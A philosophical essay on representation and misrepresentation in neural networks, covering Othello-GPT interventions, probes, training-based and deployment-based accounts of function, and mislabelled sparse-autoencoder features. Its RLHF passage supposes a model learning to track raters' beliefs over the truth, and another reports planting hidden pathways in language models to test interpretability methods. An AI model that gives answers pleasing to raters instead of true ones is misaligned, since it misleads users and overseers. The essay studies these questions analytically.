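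Both teams also changed the vectors. Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, averaged 2.68 per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction to the vectors, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

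These edits replace one label with another, whereas Harding's *ablate* only makes the probes less certain. The edits seem to be better evidence of use, since there are many ways to spoil an output but very few ways to make it fit a different board. The low error counts also suggest that the edits mostly did not affect the other squares, because disturbing them would often have changed which moves were legal. The counts are weaker evidence about properties other than the contents of squares.

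The network's use of its board representation may vary during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty may be enough. But interventions still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use its board representation as well as the shortcut.

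The interventions also show that a vector can misrepresent. After an edit, the network predicts moves that would be legal only if a square held a disc that it does not hold. That satisfies Harding's criterion, which requires only the possibility of error. Her test requires an actual mistake that goes away when a researcher edits the activations so that the probes' output is closer to the truth, and Othello-GPT's top predictions are rarely wrong. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a measure of error better suited to the test. The total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. If correcting the network's representation of the board lowered this figure, the network would have been misrepresenting the board.

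A network trained on championship games does worse. Li and colleagues trained one whose top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and nonlinear probes got at least 9.4 per cent of the board's squares wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that such a network usually treats two openings differently even when they lead to the same board. Cao and colleagues report that it produces mostly invalid games once even a small fraction of its moves are replaced by other legal ones. Probes can read most of the board from this network's vectors, but its predictions also depend on the moves that led to that board. A researcher whose task included only ordinary championship games could easily miss this.

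### Yetman's objections

Yetman thinks that representation should not be relative to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and between any other two points in the city. If a network represents a property only relative to one task, that fact cannot explain what the network does in another. Yetman's account requires a state to carry information that the system can exploit, and to play a causal part in robust behaviour related to the property, whatever the task.

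This is a real drawback, but Harding can recover much of the generality by running her tests on many tasks. If the vectors pass on all of them, the researcher has discovered that the representation is general. The championship network suggests that it is safer to test for generality than to assume it. Yetman also concedes that whether behaviour counts as robust depends partly on the task and the environment, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

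Yetman also objects that misrepresentation need not be a criterion. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is right only about the highways.

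The example of the map held the wrong way round does raise a problem for Harding's test. If a downstream system systematically did the wrong thing with nouns and verbs, correcting the label for "waltzes" might make the output worse. The vector would then not count as misrepresenting the word, even though the probes had classified a noun as a verb. Harding says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse, so she could treat her test as good evidence of error rather than a definition of it. But the map of highways does not show that a theory can do without misrepresentation. The example depends on the map's being wrong about the other streets, and Yetman's conditions do not explain what makes it wrong. A state can carry information in his sense, and control behaviour, even if it sometimes occurs when the condition it correlates with is absent. As with the doorbell, the absence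 of that condition is not enough to make the state's occurrence an error. Yetman offers his conditions as a way to recognise representations, which may not require an account of error, but Dretske thought that a theory of meaning did require one.

### How far interventions can be trusted

Both accounts rely on interventions, whose results can be misread whether or not the network's output changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers ablate, or disable, part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network was not using the information. Even when the output does change, several explanations of what the disabled part was doing may fit the result.

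Positive results can be misleading for a different reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often produce vectors unlike any the network produces by itself. Such a vector may produce the expected output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but a method that searches for the edit that best produces the desired output found them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", three of the four kinds of planted pathway dominated 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes.

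Harding suggests choosing the smallest edit that works, to leave other properties unchanged. Liu and Chen found that keeping an edit close to natural vectors does not stop it from working through a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural vectors than the other successful edits. How often this happens in unmodified networks is less clear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on individual neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a verb agreement task when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the property. This check would miss a pathway that kept every neuron within its usual range.

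The Othello experiments are less exposed to this problem. The researchers chose edits to change a probe's prediction, rather than searching for edits that gave the right moves. The model's output then had to match a full set of legal moves, which a stray pathway would be unlikely to produce by chance.

The "waltzes" test is harder to defend because it concerns a single sentence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim about a network. A probe supports a claim of association, and interventions over many inputs support a claim about average effects. A claim about why the network produced a particular output for a particular input is counterfactual, so it must specify what else stays the same. They compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

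A researcher can rerun BERT on the same sentence with the edited vector and see that the edit changes the verdict. This does not show that mistaking "waltzes" for a verb caused the original verdict, because the edit may have changed something else that the verdict depends on. Harding's control condition is meant to rule this out, but it covers only the properties for which someone has trained a probe.

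## What could give a network feature a function and a content

Harding defines error relative to a task that a researcher stipulates, whereas Dretske defined it relative to functions acquired through learning. Neural networks also learn, so training is the obvious place to look for the functions of their features.

### Gradient descent as recruitment

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one part of it affects another. The usual method, gradient descent, measures how bad an output is with a quantity called the loss and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Take a single weight *w* that connects a feature *f* to an output, and suppose the output should match a target *y*. The output is *wf*, and a common choice of loss is

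L = ½(*y* − *wf*)²

The derivative of L with respect to *w* is −*f*(*y* − *wf*). Gradient descent moves *w* in the opposite direction, so if *w* starts at 0, the first step is proportional to *yf*. Over many examples, the average first step is proportional to E[*yf*], the mean of *yf*.

Suppose *f* and *y* are always either 1 or −1. Their product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the mean product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the weight grows. If they agree half the time, the mean product is 0, and the weight does not change on average. In the 90 per cent case, further training brings the weight to 0.8, where the average step is zero.

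This is close to what happened to the rat in the Skinner box. The feature gains control over the output because it correlates with what the output should match, and no engineer has to know about the correlation. But the rat could already detect the light, while training has to build most of a network's features. The derivative of the loss with respect to *f* is −*w*(*y* − *wf*), which is zero while *w* is zero, so training starts to change the earlier weights that produce *f* only once the output depends on *f*. These changes make *f* match *y* better.

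The calculation also reproduces the indeterminacy problem. Suppose *f* is 1 whenever a picture contains a horse, and every training picture of a horse also contains a fence. The values of *f*, and therefore E[*yf*], are the same whether we describe *f* as a horse feature or a fence feature. Training can favour one property over another only if one sometimes occurred without the other in the training data and the difference affected the loss.

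Several philosophers hold that training gives a network's internal states their functions. They include Patrick Butlin, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Coelho Mollo and Millière in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). On this view, a state's function depends on the network's past, and researchers have begun to record parts of that past. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied copies of the language model Pythia-1B saved during training. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the model's accuracy at subject-verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to above 90 per cent.

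Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder to follow individual features. This second network rebuilds the activation vectors of several saved copies of the model from one shared list of features, using only a few at a time. They estimated how much each feature affected the choice between the right and wrong verb after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", the three copies accounted for 2, 68 and 30 per cent of the summed effect. This feature seems to have gained its influence over verbs between 1 and 4 billion tokens, while the model was still learning the harder kinds of agreement. A feature for the word ending "-ists" influenced the choice earlier, with shares of 45, 41 and 14 per cent.

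These figures fit recruitment but don't establish it. They show when a feature affected the choice of verb, not that it came to do so because of what it correlated with. They are also shares of absolute effects, so a feature that made the answer worse would count as much as one that made it better. A feature for "man" had shares of 52, 1 and 46 per cent, so anyone who bases function on history has to decide whether it kept its function in the middle of training, when it did almost nothing.

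The account also has to specify what makes a feature the same feature at different times. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a method that, like the crosscoder, fits one list of features to all the saved copies of the network at once, because lists trained separately partly differ. A feature can then change its direction, and even the tokens it applies to, while keeping its place in the list. So the researcher's method partly determines which history belongs to which feature.

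### Deployment and correction

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes an account of function that leaves out history. Networks are artefacts, and on this account a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. The function of each of its components is whatever the component does to help answer them.

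An obvious objection is that engineers don't know what the components do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals helped by forming plates, so forming plates was the minerals' function.

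Buckner instead defines a state's content by future learning, as the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed it. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. Buckner thinks her state already meant *cat*, because she was going to learn to tell cats from tigers. The theory doesn't require a past period of perfect performance. It is about whole animals, so applying it to a single feature of a network extends it.

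The three accounts disagree about simple cases. Suppose a model has learned only to predict text, and its training text usually names Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. A company then deploys the model to answer factual questions. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney".

If function comes from training, the model made no mistake in answering "Sydney", because training favoured probable continuations and that was the probable one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a similar case, in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong but still correctly predicts what people write.

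Many models go through a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, another network learns their preferences, and its ratings guide further changes to the weights. Williams thinks that this stage can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because false answers do badly in it for being false, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree. But raters can mark down only the falsehoods they recognise. Suppose one feature indicates whether an answer is true and another indicates whether the raters believe it, and the ratings match the truth 90 per cent of the time and the raters' beliefs always. The first changes to the two features' weights are then, on average, proportional to 0.8 and 1, and with enough training the model relies entirely on the second feature. If the raters also think that Sydney is the capital, the answer "Sydney"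 still doesn't count as a mistake.

If function comes from deployment, the answer "Sydney" is a mistake whatever happened in training, but it doesn't follow that any feature misrepresents anything. The model may usually get capitals right by using features that carry information about what people write. Carrying that information would then be how those features contribute, and so would be their function. They performed that function when the model answered "Sydney", even though the system as a whole failed.

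On Buckner's theory, whether "Sydney" is a mistake depends on what further learning would do. More text of the same kind would only confirm "Sydney", so there would be no mistake. If the new text included atlases, the model might learn to answer "Canberra" in the style of an atlas and "Sydney" in the style of a chat, but it would still be learning about text.

A more basic difficulty is that companies usually deploy a model with its weights fixed. Buckner denies this kind of content to frogs that would go on snapping at pellets forever, and says that we shouldn't ascribe ambitious contents to agents that can't improve. A model with frozen weights seems to be like these frogs. It may correct itself when a user objects, but the next user gets the old answer. One could ask instead what would happen if its makers resumed training, since the definition says "if it is revised at all". But then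 the content depends on what the makers would do, and Buckner wanted it to depend on the agent's own capacity to detect and correct its errors. He also avoids learning that relies on a teacher for the right answers, because the teacher would then supply what the theory is supposed to explain. Predicting the next token meets this condition fairly well. Human ratings look more like a teacher, but Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly rely on them.

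The deployment account gives the verdict that users would want, and it suits researchers who aim to find and repair failures. But it implies that the same weights can have different contents depending on who uses them. If another company used the model to study popular misconceptions, "Sydney" would be the right answer. The account also can't explain why the network's features came to affect its output as they do, because what users want from a finished network played no part in forming them. Such an explanation was a large part of what Dretske wanted from content. Only training history provides it, so training history remains the better candidate for his purposes, even though it sometimes implies that a false answer involves no misrepresentation.

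### Words or the world

The Sydney case raises the question of whether a model trained only on text can represent anything except text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns which signals usually follow which. It might eventually send convincing replies about coconuts, but it has never had any contact with a coconut. Dretske's notion of indication does little to explain how the octopus could represent coconuts. As Williams notes, people constantly use words for things that are absent, imaginary or long past, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

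Williams therefore considers a different relation, structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the system. Maps have this, and language models have it to some degree. For example, similar colours tend to have similar activation vectors, and probes can recover the order of historical events. But almost anything mirrors something, so Williams adds two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure.

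Some evidence supports the sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a certain vector. When they extracted this vector from a prompt about Poland and added it while the model processed other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

It is harder to show that a model's success depends on the match between its vectors and the world, because text has a structure of its own. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so vectors that mirror the use of colour words will also mirror the colours. Williams suggests shifting a model's vectors either towards the real pattern of countries and capitals or towards the pattern of which names occur together, and seeing which shift improves the model's performance more. Australia would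 be a useful test case if "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", because the two patterns would then differ.

Nobody seems to have done exactly this. Chen and colleagues pushed the vectors for cities away from their true latitude and longitude, and two models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. This is evidence that the models use the geographic structure of these vectors. But Chen and colleagues did not test the rival structure. Williams adds that they counted true answers as successes, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

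Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to a simpler case, an algorithm that gives each word a vector. He concludes that these vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He classes them as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it, as a beaver's splash does.

Mallory and Williams don't really conflict. If a system uses a vector only to predict neighbouring words, facts about contexts are enough to explain its success. But a large language model has many layers, and one layer's output might be about the world even if the final output is only a prediction about text. Williams gives the example of a model that imitates someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the true capital and then change its answer to a wrong one.

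The octopus's problem arises only for facts that could change while the text stayed the same, such as which city is Poland's capital. A list of Othello moves determines the board, so Othello-GPT's representation of the board is not a precedent for representing such facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback can connect a model to such facts, and that neither cameras nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also accept that some models make the connection in limited domains without feedback. The same paper raises the question of why the connection matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would make a model's states true or false of the world, even if the model understood nothing.

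### An error or a wrong label

Interpretability researchers usually meet this problem in practice when a feature responds to something it apparently shouldn't. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, adapts an old philosophical example. An image model has an activation vector for horses, and the vector also occurs when the picture shows a cow at night. The vector may still mean *horse*, and the model may have mistaken the cow for one. But a researcher who expects a horse feature to occur when and only when there is a horse will conclude that the vector means several unrelated things.

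One speaker suggests finding out what training optimised the vector for, though he isn't sure this is the right approach. A commenter proposes looking at the model's predictions instead. If the model predicts a horse when the light comes on, it has made a mistake. If it gives brown fur and black-and-white patches equal probability, the vector may just mean *horse or cow at night*. This test is useful because a researcher can apply it to a finished network without reconstructing its training.

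In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) provide a real case to try it on. They studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which work like the crosscoder but on one layer of one model. Each of the 32 layers had its own autoencoder, with about 32,000 features. Another language model had labelled the features by looking at text that activated them.

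Layer 29 has a feature labelled "references to coffee". It responds to "coffee shop" but also to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it wrote about a "casket".

Suppressing the feature removed a string of letters from the output but did not remove the references to burial. If the feature meant *coffee* and the model had mistaken a coffin for coffee, suppressing it should have removed some inappropriate talk of drinks. So the feature seems to concern the letters "coff", and the mistake is in the label. Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco responds to "morsel" and "morals".

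A more predictable feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responds to words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee. But labels are unreliable even in that layer. The researchers took five features with coffee-related labels and chose ten terms to suit each label. Three of the other four features responded more strongly to the terms chosen for "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" than the feature with that label did.

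Ronge and colleagues' study shows how easily one can mistake a bad label for an error in the model, but they picked their examples without trying to be representative, so it doesn't show how common bad labels are. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a pattern inside the network and for the property that the pattern is supposed to represent. Someone who calls a pattern "the coffee feature" has already assumed that it represents coffee.

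Sparse autoencoders also complicate the appeal to training because they are trained separately, to reconstruct the language model's activation vectors rather than to predict text. An autoencoder feature inherits a function from the language model's training only if it matches something the language model itself came to use. Steering experiments provide some evidence of such a match, though interventions can give misleading results.

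### Whether one notion is enough

Perhaps these disputes persist because people use the word "representation" for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts uses of the word into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that the system could use. At Level 3, the state must actually affect what the system does. Baker, Lange and colleagues insist that the levels suit different research and that the higher ones are not more correct than the lower ones.

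This is sensible for some purposes. An engineer who wants to reuse part of a network for a new task needs to know what information is available there, whether or not the old network ever used it. A probe for nouns tests whether information about nouns is there. Its score is a problem only when someone uses it to support a claim at Level 3.

Level 2 also differs from Level 1 in allowing for error relative to a task. Level 1, like Dretske's notion of information, leaves no room for error. If a brain area responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces, someone who assumes that its task is to find other people can say that it responds to the outlets by mistake. But Baker and colleagues admit that Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about what the task is.

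Level 3 ties error to particular failures. When a robot's hand closes on empty air, we look for the state that made the hand move as if an object were there. This level is the most useful of the three for repairing the robot, and it is close to Harding's test with "waltzes". But using it still requires assuming that the hand was supposed to grasp something. Accepting all three levels therefore removes some merely verbal disagreements about representation, but it doesn't settle whether training, deployment or correction determines what a system is supposed to do.
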